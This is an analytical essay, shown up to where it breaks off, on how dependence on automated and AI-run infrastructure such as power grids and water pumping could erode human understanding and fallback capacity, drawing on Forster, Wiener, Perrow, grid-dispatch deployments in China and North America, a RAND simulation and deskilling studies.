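# Dependence on AI-run infrastructure and the loss of human understanding of it

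## The risk and the terms needed to discuss it

Automated systems now run much of the equipment behind electricity, freight, transport and computing. Many of them follow rules that engineers wrote, and some rely on AI models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data. The number of industrial robots at work more than doubled in seven years, reaching five million in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The worry about depending on AI-run infrastructure is that people might hand over services they need to survive, forget how to run them, and be unable to take back control when the systems fail or do harm.

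The worry contains four claims, and each can be true without the others.

1. Organisations hand essential services to automated systems.
2. People lose the knowledge they would need to run those services themselves.
3. Switching the systems off becomes too costly for anyone to do it.
4. Worldwide coordination leaves no unaffected place from which people could rebuild.

Each step can be tested separately. For the handover, an investigator can find out who issues the instructions during normal operation and whether anyone can overrule them. For the loss of knowledge, a trainer can test how well a working crew performs without the automation, in a drill or a simulator. The harm from switching off depends on what stops, whom that hurts and for how long. For the last step, someone has to list everything a repair would need from elsewhere (spare parts, electricity, specialists) and check whether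 the same fault would make those unavailable too.

One step does not imply the next, though it is easy to assume that it does. A hospital's engineers may understand the mains supply perfectly, but the hospital still cannot do without it, so switching it off can do great harm even when no knowledge has been lost. A product can sell in every country without linking the places that use it. And if the first three steps hold in a single country, its neighbours can still send engineers and generators, so the damage would be permanent only if no neighbour could help.

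*Systemic Risks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, attributes the first three steps to competition. A company that keeps people in the loop works more slowly than a fully automated rival, so it automates or loses business. States competing with one another face a similar choice. Each round of adoption then makes the next harder to refuse and the previous one harder to undo. The broader thesis of gradual disempowerment relies on the same mechanism. The chapter compares reversing adoption to running a modern economy without computers. The mechanism is plausible, but the chapter doesn't measure how fast reversal gets harder. The comparison is also less bleak than it looks, because economies that depend on computers still have technicians who repair broken ones every day with the help of working ones.

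### Three kinds of lost understanding

One station of a hypothetical water company pumps treated water up to a hilltop tank that feeds a town by gravity. A trained model reads the tank level, forecasts the town's demand and the price of electricity, and starts and stops the pumps.

At 3 a.m. the model starts the second pump, and the engineer on duty cannot tell why. The output depends on thousands of numbers set during training, and she cannot read a reason from any of them. This is a failure to understand how a model reaches its outputs. She still knows what the tank is for and how the pumps work. If she dislikes the result, she can turn a switch and run the pumps herself.

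Some years later, the people who designed the station have retired, and one contractor looks after the software and another the motors. Nobody remembers that the level in the tank also maintains the pressure at a hospital on the highest street. The company no longer understands how the whole service works. The model is not the cause, because the company would have the same gap in understanding if a simple float switch replaced the model.

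Or suppose the staff can draw the entire system on a whiteboard and explain every action of the controller, but the company removed the hand switches to save on maintenance. Or perhaps the switches are still there, but nobody has used them for ten years. In either case, the staff understand the station but the company can no longer run it by hand.

People discussing AI and infrastructure often treat these problems as one, but they need different remedies. Research that explains models' outputs would help the puzzled engineer but not the company without hand switches. A company that drills its crews every month can tolerate a fairly opaque model.

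### Terms for failure and repair

A service has a *dependence* on a system when switching the system off would do serious harm because no substitute is ready. The water company does not depend on its model as long as it has a *fallback*, which is another way to run the service, by hand or with simpler equipment, when the usual system is unavailable.

A fallback that needs people can decay in two ways. *Deskilling* is the decline of a person's or organisation's ability to do a task after a machine has taken it over. Experiments have to determine how far this happens in practice. The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people who only monitor an automated system lose track of its state, and they take over slowly or badly when it fails. This can affect even experts. An engineer with twenty years' experience of pumping by hand may still need half an hour to work out which valves the controller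 left open.

*Recovery time* is the time from a service's failure to its return to normal operation. The harm a failure does depends on both recovery time and how much slack there is. Suppose the tank holds 2,000 cubic metres and the town draws 100 an hour, so a full tank lasts 20 hours. A crew needs three hours to drive out and start the pumps by hand, so the taps keep running. Now suppose the model forecasts demand so well that the company keeps the tank only a fifth full to save on pumping. The tank then lasts four hours, and the margin shrinks from 17 hours to one even though nobody has lost any skill.

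If the company has thirty such stations, three crews are plenty for ordinary breakdowns. But if all thirty stations stop in the same minute, each crew can restart only six before full tanks run dry, so 18 towns keep their water and 12 lose it. If the tanks are only a fifth full, just three towns keep their water. This is *correlated failure*, in which many units fail at the same time for the same reason. It usually comes from a *common dependency*, one component that many separate sites need in order to work, such as a model, an update channel or a cloud service (computing that firms rent over the internet).

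The thirty stations can end up with a common dependency in two ways. Under a *shared model*, the company installs a copy of one trained model at every station. Each copy reads its own sensors and runs its own pumps, so the water keeps flowing if the cable to headquarters is cut. Under *central control*, one system at headquarters sends instructions to the machines at every site, and cutting the cable leaves them without instructions. A fault at the centre can therefore stop every station, but engineers may be able to repair it in one place. Copies of a shared model fail together when they all encounter a situation that the training did not cover, or when they all load the same bad update, and engineers may then have to visit every site to repair them. A company can have both arrangements at once. It can also have a shared model under purely local control, in which case a bad update can still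 make all the stations fail together, even though they look safely decentralised.

Two further terms come from particular industries. *Remote assistance* means that people at a distance respond to an autonomous vehicle's requests for guidance without driving it. *Black start* means restarting a power grid from generators that can start without outside electricity. Many power stations can't start without a supply from the grid. Restarting is harder when systems depend on each other, as when the pumping station needs power and a power station may need water.

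### Where the idea comes from

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), humanity lives in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, light and conversation. Its designers left full directions, but their successors each mastered only a portion. The better people know their own duties, the less they understand their neighbours', and nobody now understands "the monster as a whole". Defects appear first in the music and then in the bath water, and people complain and then get used to them. When the beds fail across the world, the committee in charge admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. People in Sumatra are asked to familiarise themselves with the central power station in France.

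Two details of the story concern the fallback. Years before the collapse, the authorities abolish the respirators people need to visit the surface, on the grounds that sensible people no longer go there. At the end, one door still opens because it works on a simple hinge with no connection to the power station. The story gave the worry its best-known form, but the fourth step fails there too. The Machine is worldwide, yet a few people live outside it, in the mist and the ferns, and they survive.

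In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that the power to stop a machine is not enough if people understand its behaviour too late. He allowed that they might always understand it eventually, but a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it did. His best example was a draughts program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. "We may not know, until too late, when to turn it off," he wrote. In another illustration, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. But that owner could have stopped at any moment without losing much. Wiener's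 argument supports the concern about lost knowledge, but it does not address what people would lose by switching a system off.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reprints a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about the danger of switching off machines that society depends on. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people, assumes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. He then supposes that nobody surrenders power to the machines and that no machine seizes it. People still let machines make more of the decisions because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make. At that stage, he wrote of the machines, "turning them off would amount to suicide".

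Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but admitted to seeing "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". Joy himself mainly feared robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines that could copy themselves. The reasoning does have some merit, because drifting into dependence through many sensible choices is more credible than a revolt of the machines. However, Kaczynski gives no evidence about how fast this drift happens, and he writes as if humanity had one set of machines and one switch. A region that turned its systems off while the next region kept its own running would be in serious trouble, but that would not amount to suicide. His conclusion depends on the fourth step, which he never argues for.

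### Normal accidents

None of these writers explains how a well-run system comes to fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow offered an explanation after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) traces such failures to two properties, which Perrow calls complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex when no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. It is tightly coupled when a process, once begun, must finish within a certain time, so people cannot pause to think. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries hard to play safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and tight coupling turns the interaction into a cascade.

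Two failures can combine to empty the pumping station's tank. Ice jams the level sensor so that it reads "full", and the controller stops the pumps. A low-pressure alarm should wake the engineer, but the company has taken down the alarm's radio link for maintenance that night, reasonably assuming that the tank is full. Either failure alone would have been a nuisance. The tank empties faster if the company has been keeping the level low.

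Perrow's remedy was modularity, which meant dividing a system into parts so that a failure in one does not spread. He favoured abandoning systems that could not be divided this way and could cause catastrophic damage, and he judged existing nuclear plants to be among them. A rival school, high-reliability theory, is less pessimistic and starts from organisations that run hazardous systems for years with few accidents.

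The term "normal accident" is narrower than it sounds. Perrow said Chernobyl and Fukushima were not normal accidents, because the people in charge had not played safe; Fukushima's owner admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. A faulty update that disables every computer that loads it also falls outside the definition, because it is one fault copied many times and nothing has to interact. The water company could isolate its thirty stations from one another, as Perrow advised, and still lose all of them to the same update.

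### What past failures can show

Most large infrastructure failures so far have had causes other than AI, such as faulty software, attacks and electrical faults. They are still good evidence about recovery, including how long it took, what the repairers needed from outside, whether the manual controls worked and whether anyone remembered how to use them. They provide little evidence about how often AI systems will fail. They also can't show what happens when no outside help exists, because in each case something outside the failure still worked.

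That last limit would be less serious if a single AI already coordinated the world's robots, because its breakdowns could serve as a test. No such system appears to exist, though the evidence is indirect but consistent. Supply is divided. The International Federation of Robotics reports that China took 59% of the industrial robots that factories installed in 2025, and that domestic makers had 55% of the Chinese market and foreign makers the rest. Sales figures do not show who controls a robot after delivery, so the state of the software is better evidence. O'Shei (2026) reports in *ISO 21423 opens the door for multi-vendor robot fleets* that, until recently, a warehouse that wanted mobile robots from several makers usually had to keep them in separate zones or pay a specialist to connect the makers' software. ISO 21423, an international standard new in 2026, gives such robots a common format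 for reporting their position, status and availability, but O'Shei points out that a common format does not determine which robot gives way.

Suppliers, who sell products meant to fix this patchwork, describe it too. In the press release *InOrbit.AI Demonstrates the Future of Multi-Vendor Robot Orchestration and Physical AI* (2026), the software company InOrbit.AI claimed that robot systems had until then operated in isolation under separate fleet managers. Automation World's *Why Industrial Operators Need Open Platform Ecosystems For AI-Driven Robotics* (2026), written by a supplier's employee, described plants that had historically relied on closed systems from single vendors and on custom links between them. Humanoid robots, which most readily suggest a single robot workforce, are still rare. DCNews reported in *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* (2026) that about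 7,000 were sold worldwide for industrial and professional use in 2025, and that many of the buyers wanted them to generate training data.

The robotics industry has no worldwide controller, and has only just agreed on how robots in one building should report their positions. It is moving towards more coordination, though. InOrbit.AI sells software that sits above the makers' own systems and lets a business control robots from different makers together, while leaving the separate fleet managers in place. Even without a worldwide controller, two rival fleets with separate managers can rent their computing from the same cloud company, and neither a count of robots nor a messaging standard would show this shared dependency.

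## AI in power control rooms: Shenzhen's dispatch model and RAND's simulated grid

Electricity grids store almost no energy in their wires, so power stations must generate about as much as customers use at every moment. When generation falls short, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its standard value, which is 50 cycles a second in China and Europe and 60 in North America. When generation exceeds demand, the frequency rises. If the frequency moves too far from the standard, power stations disconnect automatically, which can turn a small shortage into a blackout. Dispatchers, also called system operators, keep generation and demand in balance from control rooms.

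### The dispatcher's work

Dispatchers of the high-voltage transmission grid are responsible for balancing supply and demand. They forecast demand for the coming hours, tell power stations to raise or lower their output, and hold some stations in reserve. They also check that no line or transformer is overloaded and that the grid would keep running after the sudden loss of any one of them (the N-1 test). A city's distribution network carries power from the transmission grid to streets and buildings. Its dispatchers do little balancing and spend most of their time on alarms and switching.

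Sensors send alarms when, for example, a breaker opens, a voltage leaves its normal range, or a substation stops reporting. Many alarms need no response. Crews set some off when they test equipment, and one lightning strike can produce dozens. The dispatcher has to find the few that matter and work out what happened.

Switching is more dangerous. When a crew has to mend a cable, the dispatcher writes an order to open the breakers at both ends, open the isolating switches, confirm that the cable is dead, connect it to earth, and let the crew begin. Afterwards the steps run in reverse. Closing a breaker while the earth connection is still in place causes a short circuit, and closing it while the crew is at work may kill people, so somebody reviews the order before anyone carries it out.

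Dispatchers have always relied on some automation. A protective relay measures the current in a line and opens the breaker within about a tenth of a second of a short circuit. A governor on a turbine lets in more steam or water when the frequency falls. Every few seconds, a program in the control room adjusts the output of selected power stations to bring the frequency back to normal. If the frequency keeps falling, other relays cut off whole districts in a fixed order. On some distribution networks, software also restores supply automatically after a fault. It identifies the failed section of cable, opens the switches on either side, and feeds the healthy sections from a neighbouring line. All of this existed long before today's AI models, and engineers can write down the rule that each device or program follows.

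Grids are therefore already unusually dependent on automation. Nobody can open a breaker by hand in a tenth of a second, so the backup for a relay is another relay. AI is mostly being introduced into slower work, where a person has minutes or hours to read, compare and decide.

### A year of Tianxuan-Lingxi

In Shenzhen, a city of more than 17 million people, the local utility has used an AI model for this slower work since September 2025. The utility, a branch of the state-owned China Southern Power Grid, calls the model Tianxuan-Lingxi, or Lingxi for short. *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), an anniversary report in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), describes it as the country's first "large model" for dispatching the grid of a megacity. In Chinese, "large model" usually refers to the kind of AI behind chatbots.

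Sun Zhendong, a dispatcher on the distribution network, told the newspaper that distribution dispatch as a whole receives 20,000 to 30,000 alarm signals every day and that people used to sort them one by one. Lingxi now filters the signals before they reach dispatchers and suggests how to handle the risky ones. One dispatcher now monitors fewer than 50 signals a day, down from an average of 750.

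All these figures come from the utility, and nobody outside it appears to have checked them. 羊城派's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深运行满周年，AI赋能电网故障处置效率缩短至分钟级* (2026) appeared on the same day and repeats some of the same sentences, so it does not independently confirm them. Both reports carry the slogan 真替真用, roughly "really replacing, really in use", which seems to conflict with Sun's description of Lingxi as the dispatcher's assistant.

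The gain in attention is still easy to believe. If 750 signals arrived in an eight-hour shift, a dispatcher would have about 38 seconds for each, compared with almost ten minutes if only 50 arrived. The utility says the reduction greatly lowers the risk that a dispatcher overlooks a signal or confirms one wrongly, and a tired person working through 750 signals surely does both.

The drawback is that the dispatcher no longer sees the roughly 700 signals a day that Lingxi removes. The utility describes them as invalid or low-level but gives no error rate. If Lingxi were wrong about 1 in every 1,000, for example, then about 256 of the 255,500 signals it removes from this one desk each year (700 × 365) should have stayed, or roughly five a week.

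How serious 256 wrongly hidden signals a year would be depends on which signals they are and how many a person would have missed. A dispatcher who overlooked 1 in 500 of the original 750 a day would miss about 548 a year, most of them harmless. But an error rate measured against removed signals can make a filter look safer than it is. Suppose that only ten of the day's 750 signals matter. At the assumed rate, the filter hides 0.7 signals a day that should have stayed, and if those are among the ten, the dispatcher loses 7% of the important signals. A filter's mistakes may also follow a pattern, unlike those of a distracted person. If it misjudges one type of relay, it may remove that relay's warnings every day until somebody notices.

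The utility could estimate how often the filter removes a signal by mistake by reviewing a random sample. If a reviewer examined 3,000 removed signals and found no mistakes, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would look unlikely, because at that rate a sample with no mistakes would turn up only about one time in 20. At ten seconds a signal, the review would take a little over eight hours. Without such a check, dispatchers cannot overrule the filter, because they never learn which signals it removed. In that respect, an alarm filter has more authority than a system that proposes a plan, even though neither operates switches.

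Low-level signals also teach people about the network. A dispatcher who sees warnings from the same transformer every hot afternoon learns that it is near its limit. Experiments are needed to determine whether losing this exposure erodes skill, because it can't be determined from one year in Shenzhen.

Lingxi is also used to draft and review switching orders. Reviewing one order used to take a dispatcher about 30 minutes, and 科技日报 reports that Lingxi takes a dozen or so seconds. It does not report whether a person still reads every order afterwards, which matters more than the time saved. It is also unclear how separate the drafting and review are. If one model did both using the same mistaken map of the network, the review could miss errors that the map caused in the draft.

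Lingxi comes closest to operating equipment in automatic restoration. This year the utility began using it to help set the strategy for restoring supply after a fault. Restoration of 10-kilovolt equipment now takes 1.5 minutes on average, which the utility calls an improvement of more than 95% over manual operation. If that means 95% less time, the manual figure was at least 30 minutes. However, the average covers only successful automatic restorations. If, say, a tenth of attempts failed and crews then needed 30 minutes, the average over all faults would be 4.35 minutes. The utility also compares Lingxi with manual work, although automatic restoration by fixed rules already existed, so the figures cannot show how much of the improvement is due to AI.

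Lingxi's forecasts also affect equipment that the utility does not own. When a forecast shows that part of the grid will overload, the utility's system alerts the operators of *virtual power plants*, which pool many small devices, such as car chargers, building air conditioners and batteries, and adjust them together. The alert specifies the type and amount of help needed, and each operator decides which devices to adjust. China's virtual power plants had a total adjustable capacity of 20.4 gigawatts at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026). National demand reached a record 1,551 gigawatts in July, so these plants could shift about 1.3% of it, which is useful at a local peak but too little for the country to depend on.

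### Drafts and orders elsewhere in China

The division of labour is clearer in Hangzhou, where the utility developed its own AI dispatcher, Guangqing. 张, 张 and 张 (2026), in *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员*, reported on one case in August for the newspaper Zhejiang Daily. Demand in one district was climbing and a 220-kilovolt substation risked overload. The shift leader, Mo Yajun, typed in the problem, and the system returned a map of the load and a plan for supplying part of the district from elsewhere. Mo's team bases its orders on such plans, which she said saves at least half an hour over working them out by hand.

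Guangqing has a map of 505 substations and 9,517 lines, and can trace every route by which power reaches a factory. Previously, staff had to ask several departments and compare the answers. It also takes one modest action without waiting for a dispatcher, texting local staff the likely cause of a brief voltage dip. The utility claims, by its own count, that dispatching is more than three times as efficient and that supply capacity is up 18.2%.

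Saving half an hour on the hottest days is a benefit, but the utility can come to depend on the model's advice even if the same people still approve the plans. The danger is losing slack, as with the water company that kept its tank a fifth full. If the utility comes to run its substations so close to their limits that a plan has to be ready in five minutes, staff won't have time to work one out by hand.

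Chinese officials and scientists are aware of the problem of opacity. *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026), a report in the Economic Information Daily (经济参考报), covered the July launch of a model that plans the output of hydropower, wind and solar plants on the Yalong River. The model forecasts river flow 60 days ahead. Its reported average accuracy for days 11 to 60 is at least 70%, so people still have to use plenty of judgment. The climatologist Chen Deliang praised the model but warned that AI used in dispatching must not be a black box, because the grid is a matter of public safety. He said it should explain its reasons and show where the risks lie. People in the industry told the newspaper that "AI assists, people decide" would remain the practice for a long time.

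*新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (朱, 2026) reports on a possible next step, a framework proposed by Zhu Jizhong's team at South China University of Technology. Specialised AI agents would first take on demanding tasks such as forecasting and accident analysis, then spread to the desks for load, generation, security and markets. In the last stage, layers of agents would carry out dispatching from end to end while people supervise. The team would confine the agents to a set of safe actions, apply the N-1 test to what they propose, and provide for people to take over. No grid runs this way. The out-of-the-loop problem would be worst in the last stage.

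Power grids may come to depend on shared software sooner than on dispatching agents. In a press release, China Southern Power Grid (2026) announced PowerAtomOS, an operating system designed to connect and centrally manage hundreds of millions of devices. The company says the system supports critical equipment in nearly every kind of operation in its area. In the same release, the company promotes an AI agent that writes a network planning report in ten minutes. Planners would lose some time if that agent failed, but a bad update to PowerAtomOS could in principle affect devices across several provinces at once, depending on how the company tests and staggers its updates.

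### Advice and action in North America

Several layers of organisations run the North American grid, with no single control room in charge. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide deck from a US national laboratory, shows that these layers include reliability coordinators, balancing authorities, and the operators of lines and power stations. It also lists traits of organisations that run hazardous systems safely, in the spirit of the high-reliability school, which disputes Perrow's pessimism. One trait is "sensitivity to operations", a deep understanding of how the system is performing now. An alarm filter can support this understanding by removing clutter, but can weaken it if it also hides evidence.

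In November 2024 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grid, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. Operators were still working out how to use the technology. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published the same month, reported on trials at PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States. It listed five needs a company must meet to deploy AI and keep it running, and cautioned that the technology's potential would take time to realise.

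Nine months later, ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texas's electric load, had gone only a little further. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools in use. One predicts how much charge the state's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can change their consumption quickly. Both look ahead two hours, a day and a week. Staff read the forecasts on a web page, and the forecasts don't affect the grid unless a person or another program acts on them. A third tool, to detect errors in market prices, was still in development. ERCOT listed help for operators in emergencies, such as recommending that they cut off some customers, only as a possibility.

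ERCOT wanted the price tool because of problems with automation that is not AI. A conventional optimisation program calculates how much each power station should produce and sets prices in the same calculation. Most of the price anomalies that ERCOT investigated came from wrong input data. ERCOT checked for anomalies with fixed rules, which could miss some errors for more than six months. People can therefore fully understand an automated system and still fail to notice its errors for half a year, and in this case AI may improve their oversight.

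ERCOT attributed slow adoption of AI partly to the difficulty of explaining what models do. Much of its data was also incomplete or scattered, its staff knew power engineering better than machine learning, and NERC's security standards limited its use of cloud computing. Those standards seem to slow AI adoption at the largest operators, though they were not written to do so.

California's grid operator has since gone further. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account by the software supplier OATI, describes a group of AI agents that OATI built with the operator and that now runs in production. The agents deal with outages, which to grid planners means lines and power stations that are out of service. One agent writes a nightly report and flags anomalies, another answers questions about procedures and cites its sources, and a third watches critical outages and raises alerts.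 OATI calls some of its agents autonomous, but it describes them only as starting an analysis in response to an event, and it doesn't describe any agent opening a breaker.

Most projects described as AI dispatch are still research. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* presents agents that would connect the separate simulation programs operators use. In *A large language model for advanced power dispatch*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues trained a language model to help adjust and monitor a grid and restart it after a blackout, which is known as black start. Black start is a demanding test for any digital assistant, because its computers and communications need electricity while the grid has none.

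AI that acts on equipment is harder to find in documents from North America. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, say that grid operators already use AI to isolate faults, which involves operating switches. Their source is a page by Plexigrid, a grid software company, so this is weak evidence of how common the practice is. They recommend that control depend on the consequences of an error. A customer's energy report can be largely automatic, but autonomous protection, where a model would decide, instead of the relay, whether to disconnect a line, may need a fallback and a way to operate manually.

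Stewart and colleagues address the loss of human understanding more directly than any of the operators do. Utilities used to plan for demand that followed the weather and the time of day. Data centres' demand follows their computing work, and planners face more combinations of choices than a person can process, so they turn to AI tools to plan the grid that supplies the AI. The researchers warn that this could "condition humans to not understand the system on which the AI depends". They describe how understanding could be lost but do not measure how much planners have forgotten.

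The report also describes how small utilities acquire AI. Large companies can build a model or test several, but small ones buy a finished product, have little power to demand changes, and may find their supplier gone in ten years. Regulators watch small utilities less closely, so they have moved to cloud services faster and are probably doing the same with AI. Dairyland Power Cooperative, for example, built a private AI system called VoltWrite and now sells it as a service to other rural cooperatives. Its uses include assisting field inspectors who wear augmented-reality glasses. If many cooperatives buy the same service, they all depend on it, although a VoltWrite failure would slow inspections without cutting off power. The report found no widespread regulation of AI in the sector and predicted that rules would lag behind adoption.

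### RAND's simulated grid

Each of these systems may work well alone and still cause trouble when many operators use similar ones. RAND, a US research organisation, investigated this possibility with a simulation. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) took an existing mathematical model of a grid and gave some of its operators abilities that AI might provide.

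The model has two kinds of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce. Aggregators, which supply groups of customers, decide how much to consume. Each tries to maximise its own payoff, and a common penalty applies to all of them when supply and demand differ. The researchers measured the performance of the whole grid as "social welfare":

welfare = aggregators' benefits − generators' costs − λ × |consumption and losses − generation|

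The constant λ is large, so a mismatch soon outweighs everything else. In each round, the program randomly cuts some operators off from the communication network and picks one operator to reconsider its plan. The others repeat what they did before. An operator that is cut off does the same. An operator that is connected picks an action with this probability:

probability of action *a* = exp(T × payoff of *a*) ÷ the sum of exp(T × payoff) over all actions it can consider

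The operator is more likely to choose better actions, but it has some chance of choosing any action it considers. With T = 1 and three actions with payoffs of 0, −1 and −5, it picks the best one 73% of the time, the second-best 27%, and the worst about once in 200 turns. If it can consider only the first two, it never picks the worst.

The researchers tested four abilities, one at a time. In the first test, operators with AI could consider every possible action, and those without it only small changes to their current plan. In the other three, AI gave an operator more frequent turns, halved its risk of losing the network connection, or made it more likely to pick the best action. The researchers tried 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 adopters on each side, as well as six adopters on one side only, and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 rounds.

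Only the wider choice of actions did harm, and only when many operators had it. The best possible welfare is about zero on the model's scale. With one adopter on each side, welfare rose slowly to nearly that level, ending at about −15,000 on average. With three, it rose faster and ended at about −16,000. (The working paper's text once gives six for this result, but its figure shows three.) With more adopters, welfare rose faster still, but more of the runs then fell towards a much worse state at about −4.5 million. The researchers say the grid performs well "until a critical mass of AI-enabled operators begins to take hold". They plot the runs but don't count how many fell, so the size of the risk is unclear.

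However, using a little AI was better than using none. When the researchers restricted every operator to small changes, welfare settled at about −970,000. The restricted grid was safer than one full of unrestricted operators but did much worse than one with a few of them.

Operators without AI could not repair a large mistake because their moves were too small. Suppose an aggregator with AI cuts its consumption by 100 megawatts in one turn, and operators without AI can shift only 5 megawatts per turn. They would need 20 turns in the right direction to absorb the cut. Meanwhile, the next operator to move may be cut off, may be a generator that can do little about an aggregator's error, or may choose badly itself. The small moves were also useful because they kept these operators' own mistakes small enough for others to correct, and Tapia and colleagues think the operators acted as a buffer.

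RAND's explanation in an article for general readers, that operators without AI "struggled to make sense" of the others' unexpected moves, does not correspond to anything in the model. The simulated operators calculate payoffs and draw an action at random, without trying to understand one another. The simulation therefore provides evidence about what happens when some participants can move much further than others, but not about loss of human understanding.

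The label "AI" also means less here than it seems to. In the original model, every operator could consider every action. To represent people, the researchers restricted the operators without AI and left the rest unchanged. The result is therefore that this grid is more stable when most participants make small moves, which would hold equally for a simple program allowed to make large ones. Because the main runs changed one ability at a time, they do not show whether AI that also chose better actions would avoid the drop in stability.

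Tapia and colleagues report other limits. They could not fully reproduce the published results of the model they started from. Their simulated grid leaves out overloaded lines and spreading failures, so a fall in welfare does not represent a blackout. The working paper had not been peer-reviewed, and they call its findings suggestive.

The model also lacks a coordinator. The researchers suggest that a central authority could recover the lost welfare by having several operators move together. Real grids have such an authority in the dispatcher, who can order a power station to change its output. Physical limits help too, since a large steam plant takes a long time to change its output, whatever software it uses. But batteries and data centres can change within seconds, and ERCOT built its forecasting tools to watch them. If RAND's result applies anywhere soon, it will most likely be among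 fast devices like these, controlled by many separate programs. The researchers favour limiting how far an automated system can move at once, or requiring human oversight of its decisions, and either would be a sensible precaution.

### What AI could save in a cold week

Operators will want these systems anyway because of their benefits, which RAND estimated separately. The economist Ismael Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues at RAND Europe modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe when heating had strained the grid. One application automatically adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, which more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and lowered average costs by about 10%. Another moved consumption to cheaper hours, for example by delaying a washing machine until the evening. This hardly affected prices but improved reserves and smoothed out sharp changes in demand.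 Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

These modelled results cover one week and are not a forecast for a whole year or another continent. They suggest that AI brings the largest gains when it controls equipment directly, as the successful applications do with heating systems and appliances. Most of the control-room tools in Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Texas and California save dispatchers' time instead.

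The extra reserve is the same kind of slack, and a grid company can use it up by closing old power stations that the software has made seem unnecessary. If the building controls then fail on a freezing evening, the company will be short of power.

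## Whether people lose the skills they hand over

A fallback that relies on people works only if those people can still do the job. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation removes the practice operators need for the rare moments when they must take over. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She started from the observation that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up watching the machine and stepping in when it fails.

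### How practice disappears

Bainbridge claims that physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too hard, and sets the output swinging. When this happens to an expert who is out of practice, it is hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from clumsy control. The expert also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

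Operators lose their knowledge of the plant too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. They forget classroom lessons that aren't paired with practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

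Even operators who have kept their skills need to know what the plant is doing now. On manually run plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such time, a difficulty known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Operators can't solve it by watching more closely, because experiments on attention have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. *Automation and Human Factors*, design guidance from the World Road Association (PIARC), therefore advises against automating so much that users become bored.

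Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If the water company's main pipe starts to leak, the controller runs the pumps harder and the tank level stays normal. The engineer sees nothing unusual until the pumps reach their limit, and by then the leak is large.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. The argument is good, but the paper contains little direct measurement of how operators' skills decline. The studies of manual control it cites compare beginners with experts and do not follow experts through years of monitoring.

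Later studies have measured several different problems as "deskilling". A dispatcher may lose the ability to restore power to a district by hand. A recruit who joined after the company automated that work may never have learned it. A dispatcher who still has every skill may approve a faulty switching order because the software drafted it. Psychologists call this last problem *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. A refresher course might help the first dispatcher, but the recruit needs full training and the second dispatcher needs a better way of checking orders.

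### Experts who work with AI and then without it

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that installed such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after.

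The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before installation and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

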